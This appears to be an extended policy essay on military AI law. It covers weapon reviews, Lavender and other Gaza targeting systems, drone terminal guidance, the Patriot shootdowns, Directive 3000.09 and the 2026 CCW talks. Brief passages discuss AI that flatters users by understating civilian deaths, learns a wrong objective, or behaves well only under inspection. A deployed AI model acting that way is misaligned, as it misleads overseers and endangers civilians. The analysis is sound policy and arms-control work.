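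Classifying things by how they are used fits the autopilot better, but if only actual use counted, a missile in a depot would not yet be a weapon. Article 36 avoids this problem because its test is expected use, which a defence ministry can usually state before it buys anything. Under that test, a program that ranks buildings may be a means of warfare if an air force plans to use it to decide where to bomb, but not if rescue workers plan to use it to decide where to dig after an earthquake.

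The expected use of a language model can vary widely within one organisation. An army might use the same model to draft leave rosters, translate a captured document and summarise the case for a strike. Drafting rosters has nothing to do with fighting, but the summary may affect who dies. No frontier model is publicly known to be part of a US autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so for now the difficult cases are in analysis and planning.

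Wood and colleagues compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which also have many applications, and argue that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible. This favours the use test, at least for a defence ministry. The test is less useful to a company training a general-purpose model, because the company can measure what the model does but can't foresee what millions of customers will do with it, and so must judge the model mostly by its capabilities.

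### Whether decision-support systems need review

Target-ranking programs cause the most argument because the case for reviewing them rests on "means of warfare", the vaguest of the three terms.

Buchan argues that a system which collects and processes information for targeting directly affects a force's ability to attack, and is therefore a means of warfare. He applies this to three systems that Israel used in Gaza: Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants; Where's Daddy?, which tracks them to their homes; and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures. In his view, all three require review even though people made the final decisions. Programs that only map terrain or help a ship navigate do not require it.

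A post on the Red Cross committee's blog, ICRC (2022), proposes reviewing "technologies of warfare" instead of weapons, because a force's choice of unarmed technology may affect its capabilities as much as its choice of weapons. Ranking programs arguably count at least as methods of warfare, because they change how a force fights.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the practical case that the Pentagon should require legal review of these systems. They point out that such software frames a decision before any person is involved. They warn that it might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter more, or play down expected civilian deaths because its users like to hear that. Researchers have seen faults of these kinds in experiments with frontier models, which makes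 them plausible in military systems, but the memo doesn't describe any recorded military cases.

Opponents of extending the review can cite a definition proposed by a US defence working group, which Lawand reproduces. It limits weapon systems to components and technologies with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A program that ranks buildings on an analyst's screen has no direct effect of this kind, because someone still has to choose a building and send an aircraft. The program therefore falls outside the definition, even if the air force would strike half as many buildings without it.

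Even if the program is not reviewed, the strike is still regulated, because humanitarian law binds the commander. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires legal advisers at all levels of command, and lawyers must check operational plans and rules of engagement.

But those lawyers see a particular plan or strike, usually with the program's output already in front of them. They can ask whether hitting a launcher beside a road is worth the risk to nearby houses, though they are unlikely to discover that the program has been mistaking fuel trucks for launchers. The strongest reason to review the software as well as the strike is that a reviewer who examined the program before purchase could ask for the training pictures and the pattern of errors, and could forbid its use near petrol stations until someone had tested it there.

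The objection that the category has no clear boundary is harder to answer. Buchan excludes mapping programs, but an officer needs a map to estimate how a blast will affect nearby houses, so the map also supplies information for targeting. Weather forecasts and fuel planning also affect a force's ability to attack. Reviewers could limit the category to programs that nominate or rank targets, excluding those that only describe the ground, but a map that marks suspected launchers would still be a borderline case.

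States would also find these reviews hard to carry out. Most do not appear to review even their missiles, and the few that do would need people who understand neural networks as well as law. Software also changes more often than missiles do. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, whereas Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. If engineers retrain a targeting model every month, twelve small changes, none of them material alone, could make it behave quite differently after a year.

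On balance, there is a good case for reviewing programs that nominate targets, but not for reviewing everything that contributes to a strike. A state could adopt the narrower rule without waiting for a new treaty. Diplomats have mostly focused on other issues. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) found that decision-support systems raise issues that talks on autonomous weapons have ignored or barely explored.

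### Drug-design software that proposed poisons

Some software could contribute to a weapon even if no army has bought it. The best-known example is in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022). The researchers worked with a small US company that uses machine learning to look for medicines, and examined how someone might misuse its software. Within hours, the software generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents and others were apparently new.

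The result was a list of predictions. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so they could not say how many would be as poisonous as the software predicted, or stable, or possible to manufacture. Making a chemical weapon also takes ingredients, equipment and skill, none of which the software supplies. The study showed that a tool for avoiding toxic molecules can also be used to find them. Some of the coverage went further and implied that AI had invented 40,000 chemical weapons.

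Little has come out publicly since then about those molecules. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts laboratory tests of the predictions, because it allows work with such agents only for limited purposes, such as medicine and protection. Concern has meanwhile spread to general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That is a reason for caution, but the tests did not show that the models would give novices such help.

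The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose, so a compound that is legal in a laboratory can be a chemical weapon in a shell. The drug-design software is not a chemical or a munition, so this definition does not cover it, although the treaty forbids helping anyone make a chemical weapon. Better alignment would not have changed the result, because the software did what the researchers asked.

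### Frontier models with strong cyber capability

States disagree about when a cyber tool is a weapon. Some say an attack must cause physical harm. Others, including Austria, France, Germany and Japan, also count harm to data or to the working of computers, so a program that wiped an enemy's logistics records could be a weapon under their view but not under the narrower one. A 2011 US Air Force instruction, which the US Department of Defense cites, required lawyers to review "cyber capabilities" as well as weapons, so nobody had to decide which of the two a program was.

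A frontier model complicates this because it can write intrusion software without being intrusion software itself. In that respect it resembles a lathe, which can make rifle barrels without being a rifle. Unlike a lathe, a model can also use what it makes, and some of the models whose intrusions came to light in the summer of 2026 carried them out themselves. With the right tools, a model can find a flaw and exploit it with no person in between. If a military cyber unit adopted a model for this, the model and its tools would together count as one weapon, by the same reasoning that applies to Iron Dome.

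Developers classify their models by capability. OpenAI, for example, grades cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model could reach the top level, Critical, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to Limit Access to Astra's Most Powerful Cyber Tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

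These are restrictions that a company places on its own product, and the level has no standing under Article 36. Governments have also tried to regulate by capability. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences, with exceptions, to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and developers of closed models do not publish them. The rule used the amount of computation in training as an indirect measure of capability, and applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

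An older export control is based instead on what software is designed to do. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, covers software "specially designed" to create, command or deliver intrusion software. A hacking platform sold to police forces fits this description, but a general-purpose AI model probably does not, even if it is better at breaking into computers.

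A frontier model with strong cyber capability is therefore best described as a dual-use technology that becomes a weapon, or part of one, when a force adopts it for attack. The main objection is that it may be too late to control such a model by the time someone uses it in an attack, and that stolen copies of its weights could not be recovered. This is a good argument for restricting access early, but governments can do that without calling the model a weapon, as they do with enriched uranium.

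### What the label changes

In the United States, calling a system a weapon subjects it to rules on testing, training and legal review. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires hardware and software tests for the weapons it covers. The directive also requires training in realistic conditions and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. It may therefore protect the operator of an armed drone from a confusing interface, but not the analyst who chose the drone's target.

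A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials had 90 days to rewrite it. In a letter to the defence secretary, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the department would protect its own troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the revision to tighten the definitions, because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse it with related terms.

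Export law also treats weapons differently. An American company needs a licence from the State Department to export most items on the US Munitions List, which includes missiles, while the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods under generally looser rules. Some civilian goods that normally need no licence do need one if the exporter knows they are for certain foreign militaries. Buchan adds that a licence application can trigger an Article 36 review. The Protocol puts no duty on private companies, but a government that examines a company's weapon before allowing its export is studying that weapon, and so has to review it.

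Whether software counts as a weapon has limited bearing on liability. In US law, a contractor can often avoid liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The Supreme Court set out this defence in 1988 in a case about a military helicopter's escape hatch, and it applies whether or not the product is a weapon. The defence may be hard to apply to a neural network, because engineers specify the training and the tests but not the resulting behaviour. A commander's criminal responsibility also doesn't depend on the software's legal category, but on the attack and on what the commander knew and intended.

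Classifying software as a weapon also does not determine how much a buyer can find out about it. A state that acquires a weapon must review it independently and may not rely solely on the seller's assurances. The state can fire a few missiles and measure where they land, but if a company will not disclose the data it used to train a model, the state may have little to examine except the model's answers.

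## Weapons that select their own targets, and the Geneva talks

Governments disagree about how much of an attack a drone's software may carry out after someone has launched it. Cheap attack drones have made this a practical question, because an enemy can jam the operator's signal, which gives armies a reason to let a computer fly the last stretch and sometimes choose the target.

### How a drone strikes after jamming

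Operators fly most small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drone's camera and sending back steering commands. The link tends to fail near the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone dives and many vehicles near the front carry jammers. Without software to guide it over the last few hundred metres, the drone often misses.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over this last stretch. On a small drone it usually works as follows:

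1. While the link still works, the operator sees a target on the screen, say a truck, and places a marker on it.
2. The drone's computer stores the patch of the picture around the marker. In each new frame, many times a second, it looks for the area that best matches the patch. Some versions also run a neural network that recognises vehicles, which helps them find the truck again after smoke or trees have hidden it.
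3. The software converts the truck's position in the picture into steering commands, so the drone no longer needs the radio.
4. The drone hits the truck and a fuse sets off the charge.

The simplest steering rule keeps the truck in the middle of the picture. That works if the truck is parked, but leaves the drone trailing behind a moving one. Guided missiles commonly use a rule called proportional navigation, which steers ahead of the target:

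*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the drone's sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which it closes on the truck, *ω* is how fast the direction to the truck is turning, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the drone is on a collision course and needs no correction. If the drone is closing at 25 metres per second, the direction is turning by 2 degrees per second, and *N* = 3, the drone accelerates sideways at about 2.6 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

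At that speed, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if a family walks up to the truck.

The lock can also fail if another truck drives in front of the marked one and the tracker shifts to it. This is an ordinary error. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon only if engineers have programmed it to look for another vehicle after losing the first.

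Armies can also beat jamming while keeping an operator in control until impact. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it doesn't suit every mission. Still, jamming alone does not force an army to give up control of the final stage of an attack.

### Evidence from Ukraine and Libya

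Terminal guidance appeals to armies because it seems to work. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Such figures depend heavily on the jamming, the target and the crew, but an army would find it hard to turn down even half that improvement.

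In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators still selected the final targets on their screens. But each drone could adjust its course after losing the signal, and identify and prioritise targets with its own camera.

The Russian V2U is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies around an area looking for a target and then dives on it. Russia began using it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Wreckage can show what a drone's computer is able to do, but not how its crew had set it up on a particular day. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved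 in an individual attack.

The same problem affects the most famous case. In 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied to the government had pursued the retreating troops and supply convoys of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, the previous year. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons the government's allies used. It called the drone a lethal autonomous weapon and said its users had set it up to strike with no data link to an operator. Some news outlets then reported that a robot had autonomously killed people for the first time.

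The panel described how people had programmed the drones, but did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or a person whom one had killed. The same passage also mentioned remotely piloted aircraft and other loitering munitions, so any given convoy may have been hit by one of those instead. The lack of a data link is weak evidence that a drone chose its own target, because it could be following a truck that its operator marked before the link failed. STM, the manufacturer, says that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes, and disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous.

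If the panel was right, the case supports the view that the danger lies in human choices, because the drones attacked the people they were sent to attack. Better alignment would not have protected Haftar's soldiers, some of whom may have been trying to surrender.

Autonomy in this sense is also older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, could detect an enemy radar's signal and dive on its source. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But a radar's signal reveals it, and a radar is nearly always a military object, whereas a truck or a person may be military or civilian.

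### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Automated weapons can kill people nobody wanted to kill, even when a crew is present and the software has no objective of its own. Patriot batteries did this twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as a threat to the battery. The aircraft's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and no direct contact with their headquarters. They fired in what they thought was self-defence. The British inquiry criticised the crew's training, the rules for opening fire, and the classification rules, which were broad enough to cover an aircraft descending towards its runway.

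On 2 April the Patriot network showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered launchers to readiness, apparently without intending to fire yet, but the battery was set to engage automatically, so it fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) notes that people were "in the loop" both times, but that automation was part of the reason they didn't understand what the system was doing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar conclusion in 2005, finding that crews had learned to trust the software in procedures designed for heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, many of them past several batteries. This created millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile,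 so even an error rate of one in a million would have produced a few such mistakes.

Engineers had written the classification rules, and investigators could read them and see that they were too broad. The software had not learned a substitute objective, as the truck-finder did, so this was not misalignment in the modern sense. Narrower rules would probably have saved the Tornado. Keeping the batteries out of automatic modes while many friendly aircraft were flying might also have saved it. The US military did roughly that after the second shootdown, when, according to CNAS, it effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

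The incidents also show that having a human present guarantees little. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on. The system's satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Unlike Petrov, who distrusted his equipment, the Patriot crews had been taught to trust theirs and had about a minute to change their minds. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) ask whether military AI can leave room for disobedience like Petrov's.

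### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It sorts weapons by what an operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can watch and stop it.
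- An autonomous weapon needs no further operator action after activation. Supervised weapons are a subset of these.

All of them must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is deliberately flexible and does not require anyone to approve each shot. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting.

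The term "specific groups of targets" is also ambiguous. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or whether the software is now selecting the targets.

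Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. The weapon also needs a legal review like the one Article 36 describes.

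Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior approval, as are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack. Both still need testing and legal review. A modern successor to the Patriot could therefore skip the senior approval in some of its roles, even though the Patriot provided the best-known example of what the directive is supposed to prevent. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approval for urgent military need.

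None of this has publicly changed in 2026. The update the president ordered in June was due in early September, but the department had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. It does not appear to have released one since.

The policy around the directive has changed faster. In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets, which Bloomberg later reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a shift from people initiating actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive has never required this,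 though it may be current practice.

In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo sets deadlines for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns the directive.

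Just Security infers that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon has not said so directly. If so, the Pentagon could reverse that choice without asking Congress or other countries.

### The two-part proposal

Governments have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, has done most of the work on autonomous weapons. Its draft *Rolling Text* (2025) describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A program that only ranks targets for an officer doesn't fit this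 description, because it doesn't engage them.

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which forces use them. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

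In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed allowing these other weapons to target only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A house that soldiers are using as a command post would not qualify, although the law may allow an attack on it, because its status depends on what people are doing inside. Under this rule, an army could use an autonomous weapon against missile launchers but not against ordinary trucks that might be carrying ammunition.

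The argument for the proposal is that limits on area and time let a commander judge the likely harm to civilians. An attacker who fires an ordinary missile at a launcher can look at the nearby houses and judge whether that harm would be excessive. But an attacker who releases an autonomous weapon over a district may not know what it will hit, or where and when, and so can't make that judgement about any particular strike. If the weapon is confined to one hillside for half an hour, a commander can assess whether civilians will be there during that time.

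A ban on targeting people has a separate justification, which is that a camera may not capture enough to show whether someone is a lawful target. A soldier can stop being one because of a wound or a gesture of surrender, and a civilian can become one while taking part in the fighting. The UN human rights office has also warned that without a ban, such weapons could become more available to armed groups and criminals.

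Opponents mostly reply that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. If a commander cannot use a weapon without hitting civilians indiscriminately, using it is already illegal. Russia has long taken this view. The United States has also argued in Geneva that autonomy can protect civilians, for example by guiding a munition more accurately or letting it abort an attack, and that a treaty might discourage such improvements. Autonomy can also be necessary for defense, because a defender facing hundreds of incoming drones has no time to approve each shot.

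The point about defence is right, but it is a weak objection to the two-part proposal, because incoming drones and missiles are military by nature and the rules would allow a supervised system to shoot them down. The claim that existing law is enough is harder to assess. Existing law requires commanders to take feasible precautions but does not specify how much they must know about what a neural network will attack. A treaty could specify this, but its limits might suit the drones of 2026 and make little sense ten years later.

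Turkey objected more precisely when the expert group finished its report in September. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that the report's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. He added that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey makes the Kargu-2, so it has a commercial as well as a military interest in this reading.

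### From the September text to the November mandate

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Reaching consensus meant dropping important provisions. According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons behave predictably and reliably and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch says the final text also omits earlier references to the weapons' design and development, and to explainability and traceability, which help investigators determine how a system selected a target and who is responsible.

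The report still says that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and restricts weapons that can't operate within the law. Supporters of a treaty could use those provisions as a starting point. By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a ban.

Support was wider in New York, where the UN General Assembly votes by majority. In 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution asking states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*,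 2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee backed a stronger resolution, which called for the negotiation of an instrument.

These votes are not binding, and the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

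The opposition was broader than those three. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, an RBC-Ukraine article relaying the Guardian, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. Diplomats accused Russia of stalling and said the American delegation was seeking a statement everyone could accept. Ukraine and China were among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. China may give up little by supporting one, because it has previously proposed banning only weapons that are fully autonomous, impossible to stop and able to evolve on their own, which few armies would want.

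The conference agreed on a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The expert group will keep working on an instrument and in 2028 will recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to the conference's president, Julien Thöni, in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

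Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because states have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument of some kind, but the governments that weakened the September text can still veto the next one. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

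Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the CCW, either under the General Assembly or among themselves. Governments that negotiated among themselves quickly produced treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia began to withdraw from the mine treaty because they thought they might need mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and its supporters would have to decide whether it is worth having if it mainly binds the countries least likely to break its rules.

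### Why AI safety law does not fill the gap

Most laws on AI exclude the military, so they do not cover what the weapons talks leave out. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that companies or governments sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and because international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Act thus leaves AI weapons to international law, which has no binding rules made specifically for them.

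The exclusion depends on a system's purpose. If a company sells vehicle-recognition software to traffic planners, the Act may apply to it. A version built only for an artillery unit is exempt, even if it shares nearly all its code with the civilian one. A general-purpose model on the European market must still meet the Act's requirements for such models, but those requirements do not cover an army's decision to use it for targeting.

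Other AI laws have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence. California's 2025 law on frontier models does not count lawful activity by the federal government as a catastrophic risk.

As a result, the training of a neural network that selects targets is largely covered by neither AI safety laws nor the Geneva talks. AI safety laws deal with how developers design, test and document a system, but they mostly don't apply to weapons. Since September, the Geneva talks have dealt mainly with human control and use of weapons. National measures such as Directive 3000.09 and Article 36 reviews may cover such training in countries that have them.

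### What each account would add to a treaty

If the danger lies in human choices, the most important treaty provisions are limits on what people may do with a weapon that works as intended. A ban on targeting people would apply even to a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. Limits on scale would matter too, because a massacre is easier to carry out when one officer can release a thousand accurate weapons at once. A treaty could also require a named commander to authorise each release and record the area, the time and the permitted targets. It would have to cover decision-support systems, or governments could comply by having an officer approve a target list that software had compiled.

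The misalignment account would add requirements for the machine. Human control does little good if the person in control can't tell what the software has learned. The operator of the truck-finder could supervise every attack, see a vehicle on the screen each time, and still not discover that the network had learned to target fuel trucks until it struck a petrol station. A treaty that addressed this problem would require tests in conditions unlike the training data, new tests after retraining, and logs that investigators could use to find a pattern of errors.

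An earlier draft partly addressed this. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a provision on bias whose drafters removed a specific mention of AI models so that it would also cover other sources of bias. But a rule against bias would not necessarily cover a network that had learned the wrong objective, and the later removal of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the text took out much of what would have helped.

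Each side therefore lost a rule in September. The deleted text required people to review AI-identified targets and machines to be reliable. The two rules also depend on each other. An officer who reviews a target needs to know how far to trust the system that proposed it, and a reliability test is of little use if commanders can ignore the result.

Any treaty would also need a way to check compliance, and Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in this work. They point to the 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked alike, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The same drone can select targets itself or wait for an operator to choose, depending on a software setting. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network,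 can't yet provide evidence that rival governments would both accept. A model might also behave well under inspection and differently in use.

They propose that governments agree on which parts of a military system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data, weights or logs, and that researchers study whether limits on computing power could serve as a verifiable substitute. The second proposal depends on the hypothesis that computing power tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Such limits might work for a large command system but look much less promising for attack drones, because terminal guidance runs on a computer that fits inside a quadcopter, and training a network to recognise tanks takes very little computing power compared with training a frontier model.

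Critics of arms control object that inspections reveal weaknesses an enemy can exploit. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that governments have tried for decades to agree on inspections for biological weapons without success, partly because much of the research is dual-use and in private hands. Agreeing on inspections for software would probably be even harder. Their best argument for trying anyway is that each country has an interest in its rivals keeping people in charge of their weapons. Even if it doesn't trust those people, it may trust the machines less.

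A treaty without inspections could still do some good. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and states appear to have largely kept to it since 1995. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas both sides in Ukraine need drones that work despite jamming.

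## Lavender, the target-selection system used in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers used Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The Geneva talks leave out target-ranking programs of this kind. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described a system that did roughly what its users wanted, which makes Lavender the best example for the view that the danger lies in human choices. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

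### How a score became a strike

In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians around him. Officers built the case against each one by hand, checking the evidence, finding his address and establishing when he was there. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, and the army had not routinely tracked the junior ones, so it turned to software. According to the officers, the process went like this:

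1. **Score.** Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It then used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant.
2. **Threshold.** Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.
3. **Check.** An officer confirmed that the person was a man, for instance by listening to his voice, because the armed wings have no women.
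4. **Track.** Officers copied the names into programs such as Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when a man entered his family's home.
5. **Strike.** If the expected number of civilian deaths was within a preset limit, aircraft bombed the house. For junior men they used unguided bombs, to save the expensive ones.

Lavender's exact inputs are secret. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommended building a machine of this kind. The book, which does not name Lavender, lists data that could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

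### The disputed numbers

| | What the officers said | What the Israeli military says |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | Up to 37,000 | Lavender is a database, not a list of approved targets |
| Errors | About 10 per cent of those marked | No AI system predicts whether a person is a terrorist |
| Human review | About 20 seconds per person | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| Civilian deaths permitted | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, over 100 for some commanders | Commanders assess each strike individually |
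| Place of attack | Family homes, usually at night | There was no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

Some of these figures have more support than others. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, and two gave the limits for junior militants. The quoted description of the 20-second check comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. The error rate comes from intelligence staff, who checked several hundred names about two weeks into the war. The army then let officers act on Lavender's output without looking at the underlying intelligence. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody outside the military has audited the error rate.

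The officers also contradict one another about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, much of it was over by the time the army gave Lavender blanket approval. Another said the permissive limits on civilian deaths applied for most of his service. The number of deaths attributable to Lavender depends heavily on which officer is right.

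### The denial and the independent evidence

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In September 2026 an unnamed Israeli military source said in JNS's *No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm* that the intelligence work is followed by operational planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a last look at new information. The source said that the officers who talk to journalists typically know only the intelligence stage.

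The objection is fair, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may not see what a lawyer does with it later. But at least two of Abraham's sources served in target operation rooms, so they were closer to the strikes than the objection implies.

The claim that no system predicts whether someone is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had used the system in Gaza in 2021. He also said people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had a scoring system, but not of how officers used one after October 2023.

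The Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military has publicly said Gospel, the related system for targeting buildings, helps it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

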